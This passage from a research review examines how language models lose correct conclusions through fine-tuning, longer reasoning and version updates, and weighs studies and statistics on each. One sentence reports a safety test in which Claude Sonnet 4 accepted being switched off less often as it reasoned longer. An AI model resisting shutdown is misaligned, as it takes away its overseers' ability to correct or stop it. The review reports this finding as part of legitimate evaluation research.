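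The researchers then briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The retraining contained no facts about the people in the test, so the model could answer correctly only if it still had those facts. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% when they did this after the first 150 steps of training on new people, and to 96% when they did it at the end of that training. Most of the apparent forgetting was a failure to use knowledge that the model still had.

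The same paper describes a similar reversal with a safety-trained Llama 2 model. Training on ten examples that gave the model an obedient identity cut its rate of resisting harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training on ten examples of refusals then raised it to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the original safety training survived, because the test contained only harmful requests, and a model that had newly learned to refuse everything would also have scored well.

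A model can even recover forgotten facts without retraining on old material. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on two sets of fictional biographies, A and B, and then on new biographies that resembled only B in a certain respect. The model's recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as it learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. This resembles the U-shaped pattern in learning theory, except that the model never saw the facts in A again.

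Palit and colleagues explain the pattern with a small network that links subjects to answers. It represents each subject as a list of numbers, part of which is common to all subjects and part specific to one. Let α be the strength of the common part, between 0 and 1. Training on new facts then moves every old representation in about the same direction:

movement of an old representation ≈ −α × (average error signal from the new facts).

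If the new answers all come from one half of the vocabulary, this movement makes that half more probable for every subject. The answers to the facts in A are in the other half, so the network stops giving them. But the old representations have moved together and kept their relative positions, so most of the information that distinguishes them survives. Even at the lowest point, the network usually ranked the right answer first among the answers in A's half.

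The recovery depends on normalization, a standard component that rescales each representation to a fixed length. Without normalization, the collapse was permanent. As the common shift grows, it leaves less room for the part that identifies an individual fact. At first this helps with the new facts, because their individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them, so training reverses it, which also makes the old facts accessible again. Meanwhile, smaller changes to individual facts accumulate and cause the slow final decline.

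To test this account, the researchers subtracted the common shift, which removed the collapse in the model trained on biographies. In a language model with ordinary pretraining, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts. But when the new answers came from the whole vocabulary, there was little common shift, and recall declined steadily from the start. So both explanations of forgetting can apply to the same model, and how much each contributes depends on the new data.

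Other repairs support the same conclusion. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached a small network, about 0.13% of the model's size, to fine-tuned models without changing the models' own weights. The repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' average score on general benchmarks. However, the researchers had trained the repair method on correct answers to general questions, so it may have added some ability rather than only restoring it. Deliberate removal can also fail. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), a concept that researchers had removed from a network could return after they trained the network on unrelated material. The weights had moved back along almost the same direction in which the removal had pushed them.

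The monotonicity assumption fails for the original prompt whether fine-tuning has erased a conclusion or only hidden it. A hidden conclusion still counts as a loss because the prompt is part of the information held fixed in D(S), and the conclusion is missing from D(S′) under that prompt. Another prompt may recover it, but no prompt will bring back an erased conclusion, although the model might learn it or work it out again. Brief retraining produces a third system, S″, which may also reach the hidden conclusion.

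A weaker assumption might still be true, that some prompt or brief retraining can recover everything the old model could conclude. The results of Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is nearly true of their model, though about 4% of the answers did not come back. The weaker assumption would be relevant to what a determined user could get from a model, but it would not be enough to support a threshold-crossing argument about what the model concludes in ordinary use.

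### Predicting how much a model will forget

If developers could predict forgetting from the new training alone, they could limit it without testing everything the old model knew. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose such a predictor, the shift in the model's output probabilities on the new task. They measure it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log [π₀(y)/π(y)],

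where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the base model and the fine-tuned model give to an output y. If the base model gives two answers 50% each, a change to 60% and 40% is a divergence of 0.02, and a change to 90% and 10% is one of 0.51.

They first tested the idea on a small network that had learned to recognise digits and clothes. They fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct label for an image of an even digit. The network could therefore solve the task in many ways, some much closer to its original behaviour than others. A curve fitted to the divergence on digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes (R² = 0.96). Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for at most 58%. In language models, the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

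The same idea explains why reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning in their experiments. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, one correct answer 30% and another correct answer 10%. Keeping only its correct attempts leads to 75% for the first correct answer and 25% for the second, which preserves their proportions. Supervised examples might instead give the second answer every time. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which correct labels would shift the small network least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that forgetting depends more on the distribution of answers the model ends up with than on the algorithm used to train it.

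Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2025) agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting but dispute how well the divergence predicts it. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, and measured the average fall in accuracy on other tasks. After supervised training on general knowledge, an 8-billion-weight Llama model gained 11.1 percentage points on that task but lost an average of 38.5 on the others. When trained with GRPO instead, it gained 14.6 points, and its average on the other tasks rose slightly.

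Across two smaller models, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation. The table gives the divergence and then the average fall on other tasks, in percentage points:

| Model and new task | Supervised, own answers | Supervised, larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
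| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |

GRPO always had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. But in each of these rows, the supervised method with the larger divergence forgot less, and the same happened in four of the six comparisons that Chen and colleagues report. Divergence predicts forgetting even less well across tasks. GRPO on arithmetic moved the Llama model much further than supervised training moved the Qwen model on general knowledge, yet caused no average fall. The scale of the divergences varies greatly between tasks, so combining them may weaken the correlation. Chen and colleagues also estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. Divergence seems to distinguish training that causes little forgetting from training that causes a lot, but it is a poor guide to differences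 between supervised methods.

Damage to a model's internal components may explain some of the forgetting that the divergence does not predict. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines the components that a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model uses for its existing abilities. Supervised training taught the model a new science task faster than reinforcement learning did, but damaged more of these components. The experiment covers only one model and one new task.

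Shenfeld and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, trace the advantage of reinforcement learning to its use of the model's own current attempts. Chen and colleagues found that supervised training forgot little if they generated fresh examples from the model at the start of each pass through the data. Generating examples only once, before training, was not enough. Reinforcement learning does not always have the advantage. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that supervised training generally forgot more, but a Qwen3 model that had learned from a larger Qwen3 model beat the reinforcement-trained models on GPQA. Harmon and colleagues found similar forgetting after both kinds of training in the released models they studied.

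These results are compatible with the finding of Wu and colleagues that supervised training lost fewer olympiad problems than reinforcement learning did, because the studies measured different things. Wu and colleagues counted problems that a model could solve in any of 256 attempts, on the kind of material it had trained on. Shenfeld and Chen and their colleagues measured ordinary accuracy on other tasks. Reinforcement learning can leave that accuracy almost unchanged while making rare solutions to mathematics problems rarer.

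Even a perfect predictor of average forgetting would not identify which conclusions a model will lose.

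## Experiments in which the same model reasons for longer

When a model stops answering a question correctly after fine-tuning, the change to its weights may have damaged something the answer depended on. Researchers can rule this out by keeping the weights and the question the same and varying only how long the model reasons. If the model tends to be right after reasoning briefly and wrong after reasoning for longer, retraining cannot be the cause.

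Reasoning for longer can make a language model's answer worse. The model reasons by writing text, and each new word depends on everything it has already written. Longer reasoning therefore gives it new premises as well as more time, and some of those premises may be false or irrelevant. A theorem prover can search for longer without losing a conclusion, because a proof it has already found remains valid.

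### Tasks on which longer reasoning hurts

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to find out when extra reasoning makes a model less accurate. "Inverse scaling" means that performance falls as some resource grows, and "test-time compute" is the computation a model uses while answering. The researchers tested three Claude models from Anthropic, three o-series models from OpenAI, and three models with public weights: Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

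They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one, they told the model to use up a budget of up to 16,384 tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. For OpenAI's models, they chose low, medium or high effort instead. In the other, they left the length to the model, sampled five answers to each question, and compared the shortest with the longest. These were the results with assigned budgets:

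| Task | What the model has to do | Models that got worse with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading Math | Count two items, despite irrelevant numbers and probabilities | All three Claude models |
| Misleading Python | Count two items, despite irrelevant program code | All three Claude models, Qwen3-32B |
| Famous Paradoxes | Answer a trivial question worded like a well-known puzzle | All three Claude models, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 |
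| Grades Regression | Predict a student's grade from study hours, sleep, stress and so on | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 |
| Zebra Puzzles | Work out from many clues who has which hobby, sport and so on | No consistent pattern |

On Misleading Math, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time without reasoning and 85–90% of the time with long reasoning. On Misleading Python, its accuracy fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 stayed nearly perfect on Misleading Math and improved with more reasoning on Misleading Python.

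Some differences were larger when the models chose the length themselves. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1 got 70% of the Misleading Math questions right on its shortest attempts and 30% on its longest. All nine models did worse on the Zebra Puzzles when they wrote more. These results are weaker evidence that length causes errors, because a model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong. Assigned budgets avoid that problem, but a model told to use up its budget may look for complications. The Claude models still got worse on Misleading Math with larger budgets when they were told they didn't have to use the whole budget.

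Longer reasoning did not hurt performance on three standard sets of school arithmetic problems, or on a fourth that adds easy irrelevant details, although the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens on these. Distracting remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment lowered accuracy on the counting questions by at most about two percentage points. In the grades task, showing the models examples of other students and their grades removed the effect for every model except o3-mini.

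The term "inverse scaling" originally described larger models doing worse on a task. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest whose results appeared in a 2023 paper, collected such tasks, including following an instruction to end a famous phrase in an unfamiliar way. Gema and colleagues tested three newer reasoning models on nine of these tasks. Accuracy mostly stayed level or rose with longer reasoning, and all three models scored above 98% on a task that tests a basic rule of logic.

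The researchers also gave the models 15 sets of questions about AI safety, and the results were mostly flat or unclear as reasoning got longer. The main exception was Claude Sonnet 4, which accepted being switched off in 60% of its answers without extended reasoning and 47% with the most reasoning. This change is not a loss, because the questions have no correct answer. However, a safety test that used only short reasoning would not have detected the change.

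### From two games to 26

In one Misleading Math question, someone has a board game and a video game. There is a 13% probability that the games are imported and a 61% probability that they came from certain friends. The total is very unlikely to exceed 38 and very likely to be divisible by 2. The task is to work out how many games the person has.

Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4 counted one board game and one video game, checked that 2 is even and less than 38, and answered 2. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it considered 2 early on. But it treated the precise percentages as a hint that the problem was harder than it looked, and searched for an even number below 38 connected with them. It found 13 × 2 = 26, returned to 2, doubted it again, partly because the question used the word "calculate", and finally answered 26.

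The wrong answer passed the same checks as the right one, since 26 is also even and less than 38. Longer reasoning let the model find a second candidate, and it then chose the candidate that used more of the numbers in the question.

### How the reasoning goes wrong

Attention to irrelevant details is one likely reason that longer reasoning can lower accuracy. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added irrelevant documents, old chat messages or misleading text to the questions in 11 tests. With these distractors, accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. The researchers also measured attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the text affects the next word. The models gave disproportionate attention to the distractors, especially when their answers were wrong.

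The grades task shows how a model can replace a sound first guess with a spurious pattern. Study hours were the best predictor of the students' real grades, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on factors such as sleep and stress. One student studied for 6.2 hours a day, reported nine hours of physical activity, and had a grade of 7.3. The model predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 after short reasoning and 5 after long reasoning, because its reasoning increasingly predicted that exhaustion would ruin the student's results.

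A model can also reconsider a correct deduction and drop it. In the shortest attempts at the Zebra Puzzles, models usually worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest they often tested one possibility after another and reconsidered deductions they had already made. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 960 attempts at competition mathematics problems. Among attempts of similar length, the wrong ones contained more repeated derivations and self-contradictions. But hard problems may cause both the repetition and the errors.

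Researchers disagree about whether a more basic limit causes these failures. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes them to models' limited capacity for attention and contrasts this with an explanation in which errors accumulate step by step. If errors did accumulate this way, and each step had a 1% chance of introducing an error that the model never corrected, only 37% of attempts would get through 100 steps without one.

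### How often models abandon a correct answer

To count these losses, researchers interrupt a model at several points in its reasoning and make it answer immediately. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, did this after every step and counted the cases where the model gave the right answer at some point but a wrong one at the end. Qwen3 lost the right answer in this way on 22.1% of the GPQA science questions and 33.3% of the 2025 AIME problems. These cases made up half of its wrong final answers on GPQA and four fifths on the AIME.

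Many of these early answers may have been lucky guesses, as in the comparison of training checkpoints by Li and colleagues. Qwen3's reasoning on GPQA averaged about 125 steps, each of which gave it another chance to guess right. Caldarella and colleagues argue against this explanation because, in tests with images, losses were more common on questions without answer options (24%) than on multiple-choice questions (11%). But this comparison does not control for difficulty, and the losses were largest on the harder tests.

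In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated a model's accuracy at each stopping point in its reasoning by sampling 16 answers there. Across six models, accuracy at the end of the reasoning averaged 9.0 percentage points below the highest accuracy at any stopping point. The difference was 17.0 points on GPQA but only 1.8 on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

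Choosing the best stopping point after seeing the results exaggerates the loss from further reasoning, because the highest accuracy estimate is likely to be a lucky one. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right at each of 30 points in its reasoning, so that continuing makes no difference. With 16 answers per point, the highest estimate will average about 75%, which looks like a loss of 25 percentage points. The exaggeration is smaller when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

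A fairer test chooses the stopping point without regard to what happens next. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) checked a small DeepSeek model's answer every 512 tokens on MATH-500 and took the first point at which it was right. They let the model continue four times from each of these 379 points. It ended with the right answer in 96.4% of the continuations and lost it in the other 3.6%. At 348 of the points, it kept the right answer all four times.

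The losses were concentrated in a few problems. In a separate set of 2,936 attempts, the model reached the right answer early but ended with a wrong one in 3.4% of them, and ten of the 367 problems accounted for 40% of these reversals. An average loss of a few points can therefore hide conclusions that a model loses most of the time.

Reasoning for longer can also repair an error. At 90 of the points, the researchers inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that gave a wrong answer and claimed the model had made a mistake. The model was right 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 93.6% of the time when it could continue, compared with 94.4% without the false claim. It nearly always recovered the lost conclusion, as in U-shaped learning, so errors do not simply accumulate.

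Some apparent declines involve no lost answers at all. Researchers often plot accuracy among the attempts that are still unfinished at each length. Suppose that three out of four unfinished attempts have the right answer, and two of those three then finish. Accuracy among the remaining attempts falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. Zhou and colleagues separate the two effects:

change in accuracy = change in the answers of attempts that continue + change caused by other attempts finishing.

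Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the small DeepSeek model's accuracy among unfinished attempts fell by 8.3 points. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points among the attempts that continued, but attempts at easier problems finished and dropped out of the average, which lowered it by 16.8 points. A change in the mix of problems cannot explain the results of Gema and colleagues, because they compared different lengths of reasoning on the same questions.

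### Right answers found but not given

A defender of the monotonicity assumption could reply that a model that abandons a correct answer has still derived it, even if it doesn't endorse it. This must be true when the model continues the same piece of reasoning, because the longer text contains the shorter one and any conclusion derived in it. In the example of the two games, the long reasoning includes the correct answer several times.

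The early answers that Caldarella and colleagues counted are weak evidence for this reply, because a model can guess an answer without deriving it. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) instead checks the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B when it is pressured to change its answers. When the model first switched to a wrong answer, its reasoning still supported the right one in about half of cases on three sets of questions. The share was 32% on school arithmetic, where the answer is usually the last step of the calculation and so can less easily differ from the reasoning.

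*Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025) describes experiments that inserted a complete, correct solution into a model's reasoning, as if the model had written it. In some cases, the model still gave a wrong answer.

The reply therefore saves the assumption for derivable conclusions within one piece of reasoning, but not for endorsed ones. To benefit from an abandoned answer, a user must be able to recognise it among the others. This is easy when a program can check each answer, but otherwise it requires a rule for when to stop. The expected gain in accuracy from stopping at a given point is

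P(the current answer is right) − P(the final answer will be right).

Zhou and colleagues point out that predicting the final answer's accuracy is not enough to decide whether to stop early. Suppose two attempts each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but their current answers have a 75% and a 25% chance of being right. Stopping helps only the first.

None of the 44 practical stopping rules tried on the small DeepSeek model improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. Even a rule with access to the right answers would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points. Caldarella and colleagues tested a rule that stopped the reasoning once the answer had stayed the same for five steps. It roughly halved the length of the reasoning, but the share of questions on which the model gave up a right answer rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. Stopping early sometimes prevented the model from returning to the right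 answer.

Most of the reasoning a model does after reaching its answer is merely redundant. According to *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching the answer they eventually gave.

### Replications and newer models

In other studies, too, the effect of longer reasoning depended on the task and the model. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models judged whether students' answers were correct. When the token budget rose from 10 to 8,192, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on one set of mathematics problems fell from 96.0% to 85.5%. Most of the errors occurred when a student's reasoning was partly correct but led to a wrong answer, and the model followed that reasoning. But on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to, longer reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95%.

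Tests of models released in 2026 show smaller effects. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-2B gave up an early correct answer in 1.9% of attempts, compared with 3.4% for the older DeepSeek model, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which measured how well models identified the intended meaning of a word, Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy fell from 92.2% at the lowest effort setting to 91.8% at the highest, while Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 93.7% to 94.6%.

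On a difficult visual test in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 2.4% with no reasoning to 10.6% at the highest setting. Spending 31 times as much per question on Claude Fable 5 made no clear difference. The test had only 85 questions, so it could have missed a small effect.

These scores for Claude and GPT models are net figures, so a score could rise even if longer reasoning made the model miss some questions it had answered correctly before. None of these studies repeated Gema and colleagues' tasks on the leading models of 2026, and ordinary tests may miss the effect because it was strongest on questions designed to mislead. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether those models still have Claude Opus 4's weakness.

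### Whether training can remove the effect

The differences between models suggest that reasoning for longer doesn't inevitably cause the effect. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 received the same Misleading Math questions, but only Claude Opus 4 got much worse. A developer might therefore treat the problem as a fault in training.

Lee and colleagues tested whether training could make a model more resistant to distractors. When they added misleading text to the questions, Qwen3-4B's average score was 24.6. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised it to 31.5, and an extra reward for identifying useful information in the text raised it to 33.4. With irrelevant documents, the corresponding scores were 35.7, 38.1 and about 44.7. (The paper gives the last average as 55.5, which does not match its scores on the individual tests.) Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average in both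 cases. Training can therefore reduce the harm from distractors, but these results do not isolate the effect of reasoning length.

*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence. Models that answer questions about sound recordings often did worse when they reasoned before answering, and worse still when they reasoned for longer. The researchers blame training that rewards only a correct answer in the right format, since a model can earn that reward with bad reasoning. Their method, CESAR, also rewards reasoning that is well organised and relevant to the question and the answer. It judges relevance partly by counting the words the reasoning shares with them, and it gives a lower reward for longer reasoning.

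After this training, reasoning improved the model's answers, and the researchers describe the inverse scaling as resolved. But accuracy still peaked at a certain length of reasoning, which they call a "sweet spot". Because the training rewarded brevity, part of the improvement may come from the model learning to stop sooner.

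## Comparisons of successive released models

An experiment on training or reasoning length can change one thing at a time, but developers usually change many things between releases of a model. The new version may have different training data, more weights or different fine-tuning, or it may reason for longer by default. Comparing two releases can therefore show how many correct answers disappeared, but it rarely shows why they did.

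A release can also change the software around the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that an earlier version of these safeguards passed risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable may therefore seem to have lost a correct biology answer that Mythos gives, although their weights are identical. Testers also count such cases differently. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

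### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A dispute from 2023 shows how hard such comparisons are to interpret. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, a result reported by outlets including Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

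All 500 numbers were prime, so a model could get full marks by always answering yes. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) therefore tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version "composite", whether or not the number was prime. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they usually listed the possible divisors and then asserted that none worked, without doing the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that neither version could test whether a number was prime, and that only the default guess had changed.

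Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test. On the expanded test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. If the March GPT-4 still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have recognised about 70% of the composites, which seems to contradict the reply. The choice of numbers probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two thirds of composites are divisible by 2 or 5 and can be identified by their last digit. The March version could apparently use shortcuts like checking the last digit but could not test harder numbers.

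The June version had also stopped following the instruction to think step by step, and the average length of GPT-4's answers fell from 638 characters to 4. In a second task, the models counted "happy numbers", which eventually reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of the squares of their digits. With the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. The published differences imply that its accuracy without the instruction was 27% in March and 32% in June. Since the June version was no worse without the instruction, its decline on this task came mainly from no longer reasoning in writing when asked.

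Narayanan and Kapoor call this a change in behaviour rather than capability, but they grant that it can affect users much as a change in capability would, because a prompt that used to work may stop working. In slides from October 2023, they add that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the capability. But the June version lost correct answers under the original prompt, so these still count as losses.

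### Losses in updates of open models

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted losses in models with public weights, released between 2023 and 2025. They tested six pairs of successive versions on two sets of multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), two of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH) and two of programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP). They treated the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately, because the new model was so much stronger, and gave loss rates for the other five. The table shows what percentage of the problems solved by the old version the new one got wrong:

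| Update | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 27.4 | 44.9 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 29.3 | 41.5 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 29.1 | 29.4 | 8.1 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral 0.2 to Mistral 0.3 | 28.3 | 30.2 | 23.6 | 55.2 | 23.3 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | 24.7 | 47.2 | 4.9 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 12.9 |

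In all 30 of these comparisons, the new version failed some problems that the old version had solved, even though it scored higher overall in 29. Gemma 2 scored 32 points higher than Gemma 1.1 on MATH but failed 17.7% of the problems that Gemma 1.1 had solved. Some of the failures were on simple questions. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

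Guessing can explain the losses on GPQA, where the models did little better than chance. For the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the formula of Harmon and colleagues predicts chance losses on 14.0% of all questions, and the actual figure was 13.6%. Guessing matters less on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. The same update produced losses on 12.2% of all MMLU-Pro questions, while the formula predicts chance losses on only 3.7%. Even an unchanged model that guessed afresh each time would have lost only about 6%.

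Models are unlikely to solve programming problems by lucky guesses, but the problem counts are small. On HumanEval, the old versions solved 43 to 125 problems, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those. On MBPP, the old versions solved 121 to 296, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those.

Sheng and Lu tested whether an update tends to lose the answers that the old version was less confident about. They measured confidence as the probability the old version gave to its own answer. Suppose we pick one lost problem and one kept problem at random. If confidence made no difference, the lost problem would have the lower confidence half the time. It had the lower confidence 74–84% of the time on MMLU-Pro, depending on the update, 54–70% on the mathematics problems, and 44–64% on HumanEval. Low confidence therefore predicts losses fairly well on multiple-choice questions but poorly elsewhere.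 In the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3, however, the figure for MMLU-Pro was only 30%, so Llama 3 tended to lose the answers that Llama 2 had been more confident about.

These models had only 7 to 9 billion weights, and each gave one answer per question, always choosing the most probable next piece of text. Sheng and Lu also switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. A model that could reason first or make several attempts might recover some of the lost answers.

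### Telling a loss from chance

Always choosing the most probable text makes an answer reproducible, but it can exaggerate small changes. If an update lowers the probability of a correct option from 51% to 49%, the answer may flip from right to wrong even though the model has barely changed. A much larger fall, from 100% to 60%, would not change the answer.

Repeated sampling measures the probability itself. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, gave 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions to two of the pairs that Sheng and Lu tested, Llama 3 and 3.1 and Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and drew ten answers per question from each model. The analysis adapts the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error would explain. If the old model answers a question correctly in a proportion p₁ of attempts and the new one in a proportion p₂,

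index = (p₂ − p₁) / S,

where S is the typical size of a difference due to chance. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. For both pairs of models, a change of two answers out of ten was enough.

Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with 306 questions improving reliably and 254 getting worse. Between the two Llama models, gains also outnumbered losses only slightly, although the paper's counts of changed questions range from 426 to 591. Comparing single answers was a poor way to detect these changes. In the Llama pair, it missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes it found were not reliable.

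The index is too lenient, however, for questions that a model gets right about half the time. It uses the same value of S for every question, and that value is small because most questions were always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly. If an unchanged model has a 50% chance of success on each attempt, its scores on two rounds of ten attempts will differ by two or more about half the time, but by five or more only 4% of the time. Many of the observed changes were of five or more. In the Qwen pair, half of the changed questions had a difference of at least nine correct answers out of ten.

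Cacioli also compared the counts with a chance baseline, and the 254 Qwen losses did not exceed it. The baseline comes from randomly swapping the labels of the old and new versions, which can turn a loss into a gain but doesn't make the change any smaller. With 560 changed questions, random swaps would produce 280 losses on average and no more than about 299 in 95% of cases, which matches the limit that Cacioli reports. The comparison therefore shows only that losses were not unusually common compared with gains, not that they were noise.

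Detecting smaller losses on a particular question takes more samples. With a hundred attempts per version, a fall of about 14 percentage points would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even on a question the old model got right half the time.

### Updating a model that grades search results

Search engines use language models to judge whether a passage answers a query. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama on this task with the same two prompts. The models graded passages from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared these grades with human ones. With the UMBRELA prompt, the model grades the passage directly, while with EXAM it first rates how well the passage answers a list of more specific questions.

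A loss here is a grade that matched the human grade before the update but not after it. The paper describes its loss rates as shares of the old version's correct grades, but they must be shares of all grades. With UMBRELA, GPT-4o Mini gave the correct grade about 58% of the time and GPT-5 Mini about 37%, so the update must have lost at least 21% of all grades. If the reported loss rate of 28.0% were a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades, it would amount to only 16% of all grades. The last column of the table gives approximate conversions:

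| Update | Prompt | Lost, % of all grades | Lost, % of the old version's correct grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | UMBRELA | 28.0 | 48 |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | EXAM | 11.5 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | UMBRELA | 22.6 | 38 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | UMBRELA | 6.7 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | UMBRELA | 5.7 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | UMBRELA | 4.8 | 11 |
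| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | EXAM | 11.5 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | UMBRELA | 2.3 | 5 |

EXAM usually produced more losses than UMBRELA. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small change in any of EXAM's steps can alter the final grade. In the disruptive update to GPT-5 Mini, EXAM produced fewer losses than UMBRELA, perhaps because the specific questions constrained the model's grading.

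Losses became rarer in the later Gemini Flash versions, released between May and September 2026. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's grading was becoming more stable. But its accuracy did not improve. On one of the two query sets, UMBRELA grades matched human grades 48.3% of the time with version 3.6, 45.0% with 3.7 and 46.7% with 3.8. Losses may have become rarer just because the updates changed less.

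With EXAM, Qwen's accuracy on the same queries fell from 47.9% with Qwen2.5 to 15.2% with Qwen3, then rose to 56.4% with Qwen3.5. Qwen3 must therefore have graded incorrectly at least two thirds of the passages that Qwen2.5 had graded correctly. A prediction from Qwen2.5's results that later versions would keep grading those passages correctly would have been wrong for Qwen3.

The researchers asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to compare the old and new reasoning behind the grades that Gemini Flash models had lost and diagnose the causes. With UMBRELA, the most common diagnosis, in 31% of cases, was that the new version gave too much weight to one keyword or detail. With EXAM, the diagnosis in 18% of cases was that the new version reasoned soundly to the right conclusion but then gave a grade that contradicted it. These diagnoses are tentative, because the researchers checked only 50 of them by hand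 and Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the models under study.

Chance probably explains little of the larger losses. When the researchers repeated the Gemini tests three times, total accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points. Individual grades could still have varied more than the totals, and that variation would matter most for the smallest loss rates.

### Going back to the old model

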